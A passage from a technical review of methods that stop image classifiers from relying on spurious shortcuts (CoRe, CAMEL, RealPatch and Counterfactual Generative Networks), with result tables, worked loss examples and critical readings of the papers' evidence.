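| Gender, with glasses as shortcut | 500 | 2.0% / 38.5% | 5.9% / 24.1% | 21% |
| Glasses, with image quality as shortcut | 5,000 | 2% / 65% | 13% / 28% | 23% |
| Adult or child stick figure, with movement as shortcut | 50 | 3% / 41% | 4% / 9% | 3% |
| Elephant or horse, with colour as shortcut | 250 | 24% / 52% | 30% / 30% | 21% |

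The two middle columns give test errors in percent. CoRe has the lower average error on a mixed test set when the fraction of changed images is above the break-even share.

In the gender task, most of the men in the 16,982 training images wear glasses and most of the women do not. In the changed test set, all of the women wear glasses and none of the men do. The penalty cut the errors on this set by more than a third but almost tripled them on the ordinary test set. It also raised the training error from zero with pooled training to 6.4%. The 24% error on the changed set is high for a task with two classes, so the network probably still used glasses to some extent.

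The result also depended on who was in the groups. In the run in the table, men made up half of the grouped images. When all of them showed men, the error on the changed test set was 49.4% for pooled training and 35.7% for CoRe, and CoRe's error on the ordinary set rose to 10.1%. Pooled training also got worse, even though it ignores the groups, probably because some of the grouped photographs in the original run showed women with glasses. Any training method can learn from these counterexamples, which are missing when the groups contain only men.

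A stronger network did not remove the problem. Using fixed features from Inception V3, a large network that other researchers had already trained, logistic regression had an error of 30.3% on the changed test set without the penalty and 21.7% with it. On the ordinary set the errors were 5.5% and 5.9%. (Bai and colleagues use a similar penalty on frozen features as a baseline for their own method.)

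The stick-figure experiment needed very few pairs. Height separates adults from children in these synthetic images, but in the training set the children also move a lot and the adults stand still. Results varied widely between runs with 20 grouped images, but errors were similar with 50, 500 and 2,000. More grouped images would not help pooled training, because they too would mostly show moving children and still adults.

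In the elephant task, the extra images were grey copies of elephants, which are already nearly grey. Pooled training on these copies makes the shortcut slightly worse, since they add more grey animals labelled "elephant". The penalty instead uses the small colour difference between each elephant and its copy. The changed test set contains grey horses and reddish-brown elephants. CoRe's error there was the same as on the ordinary photographs, even though the training set had no grey copies of horses.

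### Grouping by label alone

Penalising the variance of the logits might help simply by shrinking them, however the images are grouped. To test this in the gender task, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen put all the men in one group and all the women in another and penalised the variance within each. As a further control, they penalised the variance over all images together. Neither control did better than pooled training on the changed test set, although grouping by label did lower the error on the ordinary test set when there was no weight decay.

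The linear example shows why we should expect this. With label-only groups and $\lambda = 10$, its weights shrink in proportion from (0.167, 0.667) to (0.0625, 0.25), which leaves every prediction the same. A good shortcut varies little within a class, so penalising variation within the class does not distinguish it from the core features. Grouping by identity as well does distinguish them, because the core features stay fixed within a person while the shortcut varies.

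In two other experiments, they also tried an intermediate case, pairing images of different people with the same label. In a task where people with glasses tended to appear in brighter photographs, this improved on pooled training by much less than pairing images of the same person did. Even pairing images of the same person did not entirely remove the effect of brightness. With 2,000 such grouped images, CoRe had an error of 6% on the ordinary test set and 25% when the relation between glasses and brightness was reversed. They describe its performance as hardly affected by the change, which seems generous.

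### Ten people at a time

CoRe can also help when nobody has planted a shortcut. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen made five small training sets for detecting glasses, each with nearly 300 photographs of ten people. With so few people, accidental patterns are common, such as glasses appearing more often outdoors. Pooled training had test errors between 18.1% and 26.0% on new people. The penalty reduced the error on all five sets, with relative reductions of 9% to 29%. For example, the error fell from 23.8% to 17.0% on one set and from 23.6% to 21.5% on another.

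Both arms used the same photographs here, so extra images cannot explain the gain. However, the researchers chose the strengths of the penalty and the weight decay on a validation set of 2,766 labelled photographs, more than nine times as many as they trained on. Someone with only 300 labelled photographs could not tune the method this way.

They also compared the penalty with weight decay. Stronger weight decay reduced the variance of the logits both within and between groups, so the ratio of within-group to between-group variance did not fall. The CoRe penalty did lower the ratio. They suggest using the within-group variance as a rough test for shortcuts. On one of the small sets, this variance on test images was 18.9 for the pooled network and 0.7 for CoRe, which suggests that the pooled network relied on features that vary between photographs of one person. If both values are small, the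 shortcuts probably predict the label only weakly.

### The same edited copies with and without the penalty

The image-quality task comes closest to a direct comparison between plain augmentation and a pair penalty. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen compressed the training photographs of people with glasses, drawing each one's JPEG quality from a Gaussian distribution with mean 30 and standard deviation 10, and left the other photographs unchanged. The differences are barely visible to a person, but the pooled network relied on them. Its error rose from 2% to 65% when the photographs of people without glasses had the low quality instead.

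The CoRe result in the table used groups of different photographs of the same person, all with glasses. In a second version, the researchers took 5,000 of the photographs with glasses and paired each with a copy of itself at another quality level. They trained one network on all the images without the penalty and another with it. Without the penalty, adding the copies made almost no difference, and the error on the changed test set stayed at about 65%. With the penalty, the error was 13%, compared with 28% for the version that used different photographs of the same person. A photograph and its recompressed copy differ only in quality, while two photographs of the same person differ in many ways.

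But the copies could not have helped the pooled network much. Their quality came from the same distribution as that of the other photographs with glasses, so they added 5,000 low-quality faces with glasses and none without glasses, and low quality still predicted glasses as well as before. The penalty requires only that the copies differ in quality from their originals, not that they break this correlation.

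If image quality is known to be the shortcut, compressing the faces without glasses would give more useful copies. These would weaken the correlation directly, and plain augmentation would probably do much better with them, but the experiment didn't test this. It therefore supports the claim that a pair penalty can remove much of the reliance on a shortcut using copies that are useless as extra examples, but not the broader claim that penalties beat augmentation. This is valuable when the available edits are mild or one-sided, as with the grey elephants.

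The effect also depended on how strong the compression was. Pooled training did much better when the mean quality was 50 than when it was 40, possibly because the milder compression no longer predicted the label well enough for the classifier to learn to use it.

### Fewer rotated digits

In another experiment, the copies do give plain augmentation new information. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen took 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and added copies of 200 of them, each rotated by a random angle between 35 and 70 degrees. A classifier trained on all 10,200 images pooled together had an error of 22% on a test set of rotated digits. Adding the penalty between each copy and its original reduced the error to 10%.

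These two numbers compare the methods with the same number of copies, whereas the paper claims that the penalty needs fewer copies to reach the same error. The evidence is a series of runs with between 100 and 5,000 copies, in which CoRe always had the lower error on rotated digits. With only 1,000 originals, it also did better on upright digits. The result agrees with Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, where a consistency penalty had its largest advantage when there were few copies per image.

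Rotation does not predict the label in this task, though, because the original images of every digit are upright. The pooled network fails on rotated digits because it has seen too few of them, so adding more rotated copies fixes the problem. In the image-quality task, more copies of the same kind would leave the correlation with the label in place.

### Choosing λ without the changed test set

In practice, the size of the future shift is unknown, and so is the best $\lambda$. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest taking the largest $\lambda$ that does not increase the validation loss considerably. This gives as much protection as possible without losing much ordinary accuracy. They call the choice somewhat subjective, since someone still has to decide how large an increase is acceptable.

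Choosing $\lambda$ by ordinary validation accuracy would not work when there is a strong shortcut. In every row of the table, pooled training does better than CoRe on the ordinary test set, so this rule would tend to favour little or no penalty. A validation set with the shortcut reversed would be more useful, but collecting one requires knowing the shortcut, and CoRe's main attraction is that it doesn't need this knowledge.

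The exact penalty weight $\lambda$ mattered little in the face experiments. In the gender task, a wide range of weights gave large improvements on the changed test set, and the error became more sensitive to $\lambda$ only when weight decay was very strong. Training is harder when grouped images are rare, because many of the 120-image batches then contain no group and the penalty has no effect on those steps.

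## CAMEL: matching predictions across generated versions of one image

CoRe needs pairs that a collection already contains, but photographs of the same albatross at sea and in a forest are rare. In *Model Patching*, Goel, Gu and colleagues (2020) generate the missing photograph instead. Their method, CAMEL (CycleGAN Augmented Model Patching), penalises the classifier when its predictions differ between the generated versions of an image. They presented the paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2021.

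Unlike CoRe, CAMEL needs a label for the shortcut on every training image. These labels split each class into subgroups, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. An image-translation network called a CycleGAN learns from unpaired photographs to make an image from one subgroup look like it came from another subgroup of the same class. CAMEL then generates one version of each training image for every subgroup of its class, including the image's own subgroup.

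### The loss, term by term

Take an image $x$ from a class with $k$ subgroups, and call its generated versions $\tilde x_1, \dots, \tilde x_k$. The output $f$ is a list of class probabilities, and $m$ is the average of the outputs for the $k$ generated versions. The penalty has two terms:

$$L_s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{z=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(\tilde x_z)\,\|\,m\big), \qquad L_t = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,m\big)$$

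The KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \ln(p_c/q_c)$, is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

The self-consistency term $L_s$ compares the generated images only with one another. All of them have passed through a CycleGAN, so a blur it adds to every output does not count as a difference between subgroups. The translation-consistency term $L_t$ penalizes differences between the prediction for the original and the average prediction for its generated versions, which discourages the classifier from treating generated and original images differently. The full penalty $L_c$ averages $(L_s + L_t)/2$ over the training images.

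Suppose that $x$ shows a waterbird on land. The classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 for the version on water and 0.5 for the version on land, so $m = (0.7, 0.3)$. The two divergences are

$$0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.7} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.3} = 0.116, \qquad 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.3} = 0.087$$

and their average is $L_s = 0.102$. If the original gets a probability of 0.6, then $L_t = 0.023$, and this image adds 0.062 to the penalty before weighting. Its classification loss is $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$. With $\lambda = 100$, the value that Goel and colleagues chose for Waterbirds, the penalty contributes 6.2, or twelve times the classification loss. With $\lambda = 5$, their choice for CelebA, it contributes 0.31.

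For two subgroups, $L_s$ cannot exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, however far apart the logits are. Like other penalties on probabilities, it is also tiny when the classifier confidently predicts the same class for both versions. A $\lambda$ of 100 is therefore much less extreme here than for a penalty on logits.

Goel and colleagues add the penalty to a variant of Group DRO. Group DRO minimises the loss of the single worst group, whereas their objective takes the worst subgroup within each class and averages over the classes:

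$$L = \underset{y}{\text{average}}\; \max_{z \text{ in class } y} \big(\text{average loss in subgroup } z\big) + \lambda L_c$$

If the two landbird subgroups have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 and the two waterbird subgroups have losses of 0.5 and 0.6, Group DRO minimizes only the largest loss, 0.6. The class-wise version minimizes the largest loss from each class, 0.3 and 0.6, together, so a class whose subgroups are all harder cannot get all the weight. The paper describes this stage as training on both original and generated data, but its formula does not show whether the generated images also enter the classification loss as labelled examples.

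### Coupled sets and the information bound

The theory behind the penalty starts from *coupled sets*, which contain one image from each subgroup of a class. The images in a set share every feature that matters for the class. For handwritten digits, a set could be the same 7 with and without a zigzag line drawn over it. Goel and colleagues assume that every image belongs to exactly one set and that the images in a set are equally likely. They note that the second assumption usually fails in training data, and they apply it to a test distribution in which every subgroup matters equally.

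Suppose we pick a coupled set, pick one of its members at random, and draw a class $\hat Y$ from the classifier's probabilities for that member. The mutual information $I(\hat Y; Z \mid [X])$ measures how much $\hat Y$ reveals about the member's subgroup $Z$ once the coupled set $[X]$ is known. By the first part of the paper's theorem, this quantity equals the average of $L_s$ over the true coupled sets. If the two versions of the waterbird were a true coupled set, its mutual information would be 0.102, compared with 0.69 if the drawn class identified the background with certainty.

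This is stricter than requiring each class to get the same average prediction in every subgroup. Suppose half of the waterbirds get a prediction of 0.9 on water and 0.5 on land, and the other half get the reverse. Every prediction depends on the background, but the average is 0.7 on both backgrounds, so a method that compares only whole subgroups does not detect the problem, whereas the pair penalty does.

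The second part of the theorem deals with the fact that the classifier sees generated images instead of true counterparts. With two subgroups it gives

$$I(\hat Y; Z \mid [X]) \;\le\; \text{average of } \big(\sqrt{L_s} + \sqrt{G_1} + \sqrt{G_2}\big)^2$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are losses of the generator. The proof uses the fact that the square root of this divergence is a true distance, so the direct route between the predictions for two real images is no longer than a detour through the generated ones. The middle leg of the detour is $L_s$. The outer legs run from each real image to its generated version, and the predictions for these two cannot be easier to tell apart than the images themselves. A discriminator, the part of a CycleGAN that tries to distinguish real images from generated ones, measures how hard that is.

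The proof needs an ideal discriminator that sees each real image together with its generated counterpart, but the default CycleGAN used in the experiments has no such discriminator. Even with one, the bound would be uninformative, because an ideal discriminator can separate any two images that differ in even one pixel. Each $G$ is then $\ln 2$, and the right-hand side exceeds the largest possible value of the left-hand side. $G$ can be small if it instead compares all the real images of a subgroup with all the generated ones. However, it would also be small for a generator that replaced each bird with a different, equally realistic one, and the bound would no longer hold for individual images. The theorem explains why $L_s$ is sensible to penalise, but it does not guarantee that a trained classifier ignores the background.

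The method depends on the generator leaving the bird unchanged. For Waterbirds, Goel and colleagues trained one CycleGAN per class, using only as many images from each subgroup as the class's rare subgroup contains (56 or 184). Romiti, Inskip and colleagues (2022) examined generated Waterbirds images in *RealPatch* and found that the CycleGAN often added artefacts and often removed the bird when it translated land into water. When the bird is missing, the pair penalty trains the classifier to give the same prediction with and without a bird.

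### Worst-group accuracy against Group DRO

| Test set | ERM | Group DRO | CAMEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd digits, zigzag line as shortcut | 71.5% | 93.3% | 97.8% |
| Waterbirds | 72.7% | 83.8% | 89.1% |
| CelebA hair colour, undersampled | 62.2% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
| ISIC skin lesions, bandage as shortcut | 65.6% | 65.0% | 77.5% |

The figures are worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs. On Waterbirds, Group DRO and CAMEL both had standard deviations of about 0.4 points, so variation between runs does not explain CAMEL's lead of 5.3 points. Tuning does not explain it either, since each method was tried with eight combinations of settings.

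The CelebA result is much weaker. CAMEL's lead is 1.7 points, or about three of the 180 blond men in the test set, while Group DRO's standard deviation is 3.1 points. The paper gives CAMEL's average accuracy on blond men as 83.5%, so its average worst-group accuracy cannot be higher than that. Goel and colleagues cut the number of dark-haired women in the training set from 71,629 to 4,054 to strengthen the shortcut, so these figures are not comparable with those of Sagawa and colleagues.

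In the digits experiment, 99% of the even digits are clean and 99% of the odd ones have a zigzag line. Goel and colleagues also estimated how much information about the line the classifier's final features contain once the class is known. Out of a maximum of 0.69, the estimate was 0.67 for ERM, 0.33 for Group DRO and 0.02 for CAMEL. Group DRO still classified more than 93% of the worst group correctly, so high worst-group accuracy does not require features that are invariant to the line.

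In the ISIC collection of skin lesion photographs, about half of the benign lesions have a coloured bandage next to them and none of the malignant ones do, so a classifier can learn that a bandage means "benign". Only the benign class has subgroups, and CAMEL generated versions with and without a bandage only for benign images. Accuracy on malignant lesions rose from 65.6% with ERM to 78.9% with CAMEL.

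CAMEL may not have made that gain by ignoring bandages. ERM and CAMEL both had an area under the ROC curve of 92.5%, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random malignant lesion as more suspicious than a random benign one. Since CAMEL ranks lesions no better than ERM but gets more of the malignant ones right, it probably just calls more lesions malignant. In line with this, CAMEL's worst-group accuracy is below its accuracy on malignant lesions, so a benign subgroup did worst in at least one run. Goel and colleagues pasted bandages onto malignant lesions to test the shortcut directly, but they used these images for heat maps of the classifier's attention and gave no accuracy for them. They also tried 16 combinations of settings for CAMEL here and six for Group DRO, and an appendix lists the same ISIC figures as validation results.

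### What happens as λ changes

On Waterbirds, Goel and colleagues varied $\lambda$ and the source of the pairs. One source was "generic augmentations" such as random rotations, flips, colour changes and blanked-out patches, which do not target the background. They also applied the penalty to unedited images of different birds from the same class but different subgroups.

| Source of the pairs | λ = 20 | λ = 50 | λ = 200 |
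|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited images, paired across subgroups | 74.2% | 71.9% | 74.2% |
| Generic augmentations | 87.5% | 88.5% | 79.2% |
| CAMEL | 82.0% | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| CAMEL plus generic augmentations | 89.1% | 90.6% | 53.5% |

The unedited pairs did worst except at the largest $\lambda$, where the combined arm collapsed. Two different waterbirds differ in shape and pose as well as background, so the penalty also acts on features the classifier should use. CoRe's experiments with pairs of different people were consistent with this.

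With a stronger penalty, CAMEL did better and generic augmentations did worse. This would make sense if the generated versions mostly keep the bird intact while the generic operations sometimes hide its bill with a blank patch or change its colour so that it looks like another species. A weak penalty lets the classifier predict differently on some of these bad pairs, but a strong one forces its predictions to match on them too. Combining both kinds of edit gave the best score in the table at $\lambda = 50$ and the worst at $\lambda = 200$.

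With each method at its best $\lambda$, CAMEL leads generic augmentations by only half a point, though Goel and colleagues read the table as support for learned edits. All but one of the twelve accuracies are multiples of 1/384, as they would be for three runs scored on 128 images each. The waterbird groups in the validation set have 133 images, enough for eight full batches of 16, so the table probably shows validation accuracy, and the half point is two images out of 384. The generic edits need neither a CycleGAN nor shortcut labels, although the worst-subgroup objective still needs the labels. CAMEL has a clearer advantage in balance, since the largest gap between two subgroups of a class was 3.1 points at its best $\lambda$, compared with 6.5 for generic augmentations.

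The form of the penalty mattered less than its strength. Replacing the penalty with the loss from AugMix, an earlier augmentation method that averages the original with its edited copies, lowered CAMEL's worst-group accuracy by 2.5 points. Replacing the penalty with a simple KL divergence from the original to each version lowered it by 0.8 points.

### How much of the gain belongs to the penalty

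The table has no result for $\lambda = 0$, so it does not show how well the generated images and the worst-subgroup objective work without a penalty. The search on the digits did include $\lambda = 0$, but the paper reports only the selected value, 5.

In an appendix, Goel and colleagues report one of the missing comparisons, between the full pipeline and plain augmentation, which adds generated images to the training set and trains with ERM. On Waterbirds, plain augmentation with CycleGAN images reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9%, compared with 89.1% for the full pipeline. With another generator, Augmented CycleGAN, the figures were 63.1% and 84.9%. The 63.1% is well below the 72.7% that ERM reached without generated images.

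The 12-point difference for the CycleGAN images includes the effect of the worst-subgroup objective as well as the penalty, because the full pipeline uses both. The Waterbirds figures allow a rough estimate of the penalty's share. Adding CycleGAN images to ERM gained 4.2 points, and replacing ERM with Group DRO gained 11.1 points without them. If the two gains add up, they reach 88.0%, which leaves about one point for the penalty. If each instead removes a fixed fraction of the remaining errors, they reach 86.3%, which leaves about three points.

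The $\lambda$ ablation suggests the penalty has a larger effect. CAMEL gained seven points between $\lambda = 20$ and $\lambda = 200$, with the same generated images and the same objective. At $\lambda = 20$ it scored 82.0%, slightly below Group DRO's test accuracy without generated images, which doesn't fit the assumption that the gains are additive. Generated images may help ERM but add little once the objective already protects the rare groups, unless the penalty is strong. The paper doesn't include a run with generated images, the worst-subgroup objective and no penalty, which would settle this.

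On CelebA, the full pipeline did worse than Group DRO, which reached 82.2% without any generated faces. With faces generated by StarGAN v2, a face-translation network, the full pipeline reached 80.7% and plain augmentation 65.9%.

Goel and colleagues also plotted the loss on landbirds photographed over water, a subgroup with 184 training images. Group DRO fitted these images closely but did much worse on validation images from the same subgroup, and CAMEL narrowed this gap. Less overfitting is a plausible reason for the penalty to help, because Group DRO only gives more weight to the same 184 photographs, while CAMEL also trains on a generated water version of each of the 3,498 landbirds photographed on land. But CAMEL used both the penalty and the generated images in this comparison, so the plot cannot separate their effects.

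### RealPatch: matching real photographs

Romiti and colleagues keep the worst-subgroup objective and the self-consistency term but replace the generated versions with real photographs. Their method needs less computation and provides a comparison between real photographs and generated versions, which CAMEL lacks.

For each image, they look for the most similar one with the opposite value of the shortcut. A pretrained network represents every image as 2,048 numbers. A logistic regression on these numbers estimates the probability that the image belongs to one shortcut group, such as images of men. This probability is the *propensity score*, a standard tool in observational studies. They usually discard images with a score below 0.1 or above 0.9, since a face with a very high score for being male, for example, has no close female counterpart. They then pair each remaining image with the nearest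 one from the other group, measured by the 2,048 numbers.

They check the result by comparing the two groups' averages on each of the 2,048 numbers, as a medical statistician would for a matched trial. A number counts as balanced if the averages differ by at most 0.1 standard deviations. On CelebA, matching raised the count of balanced numbers from 348 to 1,977. On Waterbirds, it raised the count from 376 to 1,436, but only to 852 if the images with extreme scores stayed in.

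The matching ignores the class label, so it can pair images from different classes. On CelebA, paired images usually had the same pose, expression and accessories, and often the same hair colour, which is the label. When the hair colours differ, the penalty pushes the classifier towards the same prediction for a blond and a dark-haired face. In most Waterbirds pairs, the birds had the same main colour.

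No new image enters the training set, and the pairs affect training only through the penalty. The worst-subgroup objective alone is therefore the same method at $\lambda = 0$:

| Test set | Objective alone | With penalty on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, undersampled | 83.0% (1.4) | 84.8% (0.9) |
| Waterbirds | 83.1% (3.7) | 84.4% (2.5) |
| iWildCam-small | 75.5% (3.6) | 76.7% (3.2) |

The table gives worst-group accuracy over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The last dataset, iWildCam-small, has two bird species at two camera-trap locations and 2,005 training images. Worst-group accuracy was 1.2 to 1.9 points higher with the penalty on all three datasets, but on Waterbirds and iWildCam-small the gain was smaller than the standard deviation of either method. The gap between the best and worst groups also narrowed on all three, for example from 6.6 to 4.4 points on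 Waterbirds.

The penalty arm had more chances to find good settings because Romiti and colleagues also searched over $\lambda$, trying 144 combinations on Waterbirds compared with 36 for the objective alone. They selected settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The search included $\lambda = 0$ but never selected it in nine runs. This is mild evidence for the penalty, since nine random picks from the same lists would all be above zero about 8% of the time.

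Romiti and colleagues also reran CAMEL with its original code and got lower scores than the published ones. On Waterbirds it reached 76.8% instead of 89.1%, with a standard deviation of 18 points, so at least one of the three runs must have scored very low. On CelebA it reached 81.5% instead of 83.9%. The worst-subgroup objective alone did better on both datasets. The comparison is not quite even, because they tuned that objective themselves but took CAMEL's settings from Goel and colleagues. They also drew a new random split of the data for each Waterbirds run, whereas the original experiments kept one split and varied only the starting weights.

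These reruns used the training epoch that did best on validation data. The final epoch gave 68.1% on Waterbirds and 58.0% on CelebA, about 9 and 24 points lower. Any estimate of what the penalty adds to CAMEL is smaller than this effect of choosing the epoch.

Romiti and colleagues also trained on matched pairs as ordinary examples, without a penalty. They used the imSitu collection, which shows people in 211 activities, with the person's gender as the shortcut. They then measured how well a second classifier could guess the gender from the first one's predicted activities. Its accuracy fell from 76.8% to 68.8%, while the first classifier's mean average precision (a score for recognising the activities) fell from 41.1 to 38.7. Balancing the numbers of men and women within each activity, without matching, reduced the second classifier's accuracy less, to 74.8%, and the first one's precision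 more, to 34.6. Matched images are therefore useful as plain training data too, at least when gender is the shortcut. The experiment did not test adding the penalty.

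## Counterfactual Generative Networks: separate generators for shape, texture and background

CAMEL's CycleGAN redraws the whole photograph, so it can damage the bird while changing the scene behind it. Sauer and Geiger's Counterfactual Generative Network (CGN) instead generates an object's shape, texture and background separately and then combines them, so changing one part leaves the other two as they were. CGN needs class labels but not the shortcut labels that CAMEL requires for every training image.

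### Independent mechanisms

A *structural causal model* describes a system as a list of assignments, one for each variable. Each assignment computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and a random noise term. Sauer and Geiger use four assignments for an image with one main object:

$$M := f_{\text{shape}}(Y_1, U_1), \quad F := f_{\text{text}}(Y_2, U_2), \quad B := f_{\text{bg}}(Y_3, U_3), \quad X := C(M, F, B)$$

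$M$ is a mask that marks the object's outline, $F$ is the object's surface, $B$ is the background, and $C$ combines them into the image $X$. The $Y$s are class labels. The noise terms $U$ determine everything the labels don't, such as which of many possible ostrich outlines appears. The functions are independent mechanisms, because replacing one does not change the others. In ordinary photographs the three labels agree. An ostrich outline comes with feathers and usually with dry grassland, so a classifier can predict the class from the outline, the surface or the background alone.

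An *intervention* overrides one assignment, for example by setting $Y_3$ to "speedboat" so that the background shows water. With new noise, this gives some ostrich on water. A counterfactual image combines the intervention with the original noise, so it shows the same ostrich. Making a counterfactual of a real photograph would first require inferring its noise, a step called abduction. The CGN has no such step and only recombines parts that it generated itself, whose noise is known.

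A generator that only imitates its training images cannot make new combinations. Sauer and Geiger illustrate this with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. They trained one on coloured MNIST, where each digit has its own colour, using two numbers per image. Changing one number changed both colour and shape. If every zero in the training data is red, nothing in the data separates colour from shape, so the separation has to come from assumptions built into the generator.

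### Generating and combining the parts

For digits, Sauer and Geiger train the networks from scratch. For ImageNet, they start from BigGAN, an existing generator that turns random noise and a class label into a realistic image. Each of the three mechanisms begins as a copy of BigGAN. In every training step, the three copies and an unmodified BigGAN receive the same noise and label, and the combined image has to match the unmodified BigGAN's image. The CGN therefore trains on BigGAN's output, without real photographs.

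The combining rule is fixed and has nothing to learn:

$$x = m \cdot f + (1 - m) \cdot b$$

It applies to each pixel separately. Where the mask $m$ is 1, the image shows the surface $f$, and where $m$ is 0 it shows the background $b$. A value of 0.5 gives an equal mix.

The *reconstruction loss* measures how far $x$ is from the target, BigGAN's image. It compares the two pixel by pixel and by their features inside VGG16, a pretrained classifier (the feature comparison is called a *perceptual* loss). At the start of training, $f$ and $b$ are both complete copies of the target, so any mask gives the right image. The other losses then push each part towards its own role.

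For the shape, U2-Net, a network pretrained on 10,553 images to outline the most prominent object in a picture, turns the output of one BigGAN copy into a mask. One loss pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1 by penalising its entropy, which is 1 bit at 0.5 and zero at either end. Another loss keeps the average mask value between 0.1 and 0.9, so the object fills between 10% and 90% of the image. (The formula in the paper penalises every average other than exactly 0.1, which is probably a misprint.) U2-Net by itself also marks things that do not belong to the class, such as parts of trees next to an elephant. Fine-tuning the BigGAN copy reduces this problem because the copy learns to exaggerate the object's features.

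For the texture, the method takes 36 patches of 15 by 15 pixels from the places where the mask is closest to 1, arranges them in a 6 by 6 grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. A perceptual loss makes $f$ resemble the grid. During training, the background in $f$ gradually turns into more of the object's surface, until feathers, for example, cover the whole picture. The patches are small enough to break up the object's outline but large enough to keep local details such as an eye. For digits, the method is simpler and uses a layer that cuts the image into patches and shuffles them.

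The third BigGAN copy generates the background. Its output goes through the same U2-Net, but training now *minimises* the prominence of whatever U2-Net finds. The object shrinks and finally disappears, and the copy learns to fill the gap. Sauer and Geiger credit this mainly to BigGAN, which can already generate realistic backgrounds, so training only has to remove the object. The digit version uses a second texture network for the background, since its backgrounds need no overall layout.

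### Why the mask collapses without these losses

Sauer and Geiger removed one loss at a time to check that each was necessary. They measured the mask's average value and the inception score, an automatic rating of the quality and variety of generated images. BigGAN's inception score is 202.9.

| Loss removed | Inception score | Average mask value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 130.2 | 0.3 |
| Shape | 85.9 | 0.2 |
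| Texture | 198.4 | 0.9 |
| Background | 195.6 | 0.1 |
| Reconstruction | 38.4 | 0.3 |

Without the texture loss, $f$ can remain BigGAN's complete image, while the background loss removes the object from $b$. Because $b$ then no longer matches the target, the easiest way to reconstruct the target is to show $f$ everywhere, and the mask grows to 0.9, the upper limit of its allowed range. Without the background loss, $b$ stays complete while $f$ becomes texture, and the mask shrinks to 0.1. In both cases one mechanism produces almost the whole image, so giving the mechanisms different labels would recombine very little.

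These two failures have the best inception scores of the five versions because their images are almost the same as BigGAN's, so a high score is not evidence that a generator has separated the parts. Removing the shape loss gives partly transparent masks that mix surface and background. Removing the reconstruction loss leaves nothing to make the parts fit together.

### Predicting the label of one mechanism

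After training, each mechanism can take its own class label, so 1,000 classes give a billion combinations of shape, texture and background. One of Sauer and Geiger's images combines the shape of an ostrich, the texture of a strawberry and an underwater background from a class related to diving. An ordinary classifier labels it a strawberry.

The ImageNet classifier is a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with three separate final layers, or heads, each with an ordinary classification loss. For this image, the correct answer is "ostrich" for the shape head, "strawberry" for the texture head and the diving class for the background head. Because the three labels are drawn independently, texture and background carry no information about the shape label, so the shape head can lower its loss only by using the outline. For digits, a single classifier predicts the shape label.

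The invariance comes from randomised data, as with Xiao and colleagues' random backgrounds. Sauer and Geiger compare it to domain randomisation in robotics, which randomly varies everything irrelevant to a robot's task during training. No term in the loss compares two images, so this is plain augmentation with $\lambda = 0$.

On ImageNet, half of each training batch consists of real photographs. For these, the classifier averages the logits of its three heads and learns to predict the class from the average. Shape, texture and background all agree with the class in a real photograph, so this half of the training still rewards shortcuts, including in the shape head. The classifier also averages the heads for its final prediction, so it uses texture and background by design.

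The choice of mechanisms determines which features count as core. The mask records an object's position and size as well as its outline, so the shape head can use position and size too. Texture counts as a shortcut, although the coat is one of the clearest differences between a cheetah and a leopard.

### Sets of images that share the same noise

Sauer and Geiger found that sets of counterfactual images with the same noise but different labels worked better as training data than images that each had their own noise. When they varied the number of images per noise draw in an experiment on digits, larger sets again worked better. They suggest that such sets give a more stable signal of the feature that stays the same.

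The classification loss does not use the fact that two images share their noise, so the advantage must come from the composition of the training set. Ten separate draws may happen to show one style of 7 mostly in blue, whereas a full set shows the same 7 once in each colour, so colour and outline are exactly unrelated within the set. The disadvantage is that the same number of images covers fewer outlines.

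The evidence for this effect is weak. Bagad, Hilders and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of “Counterfactual Generative Networks”*, repeated the digit experiment and found no clear difference between set sizes. Neither team added a pair penalty, which would have used the shared noise directly.

The total number of recombined images matters more. With 50,000 real digits, Sauer and Geiger found that more recombined images always helped, but that fewer than 10,000 gave hardly any improvement over the real images alone. The two-feature model behaves similarly. When the shortcut is reversed, training with one randomised copy for every five originals gives 34% accuracy, while 20 copies per original give 83%, almost the accuracy of a classifier that ignores the shortcut.

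### Results on digits

Sauer and Geiger used coloured MNIST and two harder versions. Double-coloured MNIST adds a background colour that also predicts the class, and Wildlife MNIST replaces the colours with striped and veined textures. In all three test sets, only the shape matches the class, and random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

| Training | Coloured | Double-coloured | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
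| Real images only (ERM) | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Real images and ordinary GAN samples | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, 2 environments | 59.8% | 67.7% | 11.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, 5 environments | – | 78.9% | 76.8% |
| Learning not to learn | 81.8% | 69.9% | 11.5% |
| Real and recombined images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

The row with ordinary GAN samples is a control for training set size. An ordinary GAN (a generator trained to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones) adds images without recombining their parts. Its samples raised accuracy by less than five points on coloured MNIST and by less than one on the other datasets, so nearly all of the gain from counterfactual images comes from the recombination, not the larger training set.

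The comparison with the other methods is less even, because each needs different information. Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimisation needs several training environments. Learning not to learn needs a known shortcut, and trains features that contain no information about it. The CGN needs neither, but it builds in the assumptions that an image consists of a mask, a surface and a background, and that the mask determines the class.

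### Shape bias and the background gap

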